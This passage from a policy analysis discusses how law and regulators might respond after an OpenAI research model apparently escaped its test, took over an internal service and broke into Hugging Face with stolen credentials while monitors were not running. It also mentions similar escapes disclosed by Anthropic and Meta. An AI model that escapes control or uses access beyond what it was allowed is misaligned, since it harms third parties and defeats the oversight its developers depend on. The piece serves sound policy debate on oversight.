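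Arnold and Llerena expect unreleased models to become a larger gap in the law, because developers may run them with fewer safeguards and the public may know nothing about them. OpenAI has since asked California to extend its law to models in training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's.

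### What neither instrument reaches

If OpenAI's research model was below the limit, the main protection left was the fear of a lawsuit, which wasn't enough to make the company stop the test in June. Damages for a break-in like this would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI's response, which included delaying its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, may well cost it more than the damages would.

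Open weights are harder to deal with. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A limit on training doesn't restrict how people use a legal model once someone has published or stolen its weights, and a group of agents can do serious harm far below Aguirre's speed limit. A victim also has to find out who ran the agents. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection partly because the same stolen credentials turned up in both investigations, and a deliberate attacker would try not to leave such clues.

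A foreign developer with no assets in the United States may ignore an American judgment. Locked chips could help, because a regulator can refuse a licence to a company that no American court can reach. But the refusal would work only on locked chips, and a regulator enforcing only a compute limit would have no reason to refuse a developer that stayed below it.

### Disclosure, licensing and inspection

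OpenAI's detailed account is useful to regulators, but also to anyone who wants to sue the company. OpenAI published it on 26 August, and LASST sued less than five weeks later. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Another company might decide to publish less or investigate less closely. But hiding an incident is also risky, especially when the victim has already gone to the police, as Hugging Face had.

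Arnold and Llerena would make reporting compulsory, so that a company gains less by keeping quiet. They would also protect confidential information, let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and set minimum standards for risk assessments so that nobody benefits from skipping them. A legislature could go further and bar the use of the reports in damages suits. American law already does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, though victims can still prove the underlying facts in other ways.

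Regulators also need the power to demand information. The EU's AI Office demanded it from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December it was assessing their replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales.

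Before the break-in, a licensing agency could have required OpenAI to monitor every test of a highly capable model, report the takeover of its internal service on 5 July, and get permission before resuming two days later. An inspector might well have missed the unknown software flaws, as OpenAI did, but could easily have seen that the monitors weren't running.

Licensing would also slow the tests developers run to find out whether a model is dangerous. A legislature could exempt safety tests, but that exemption would have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
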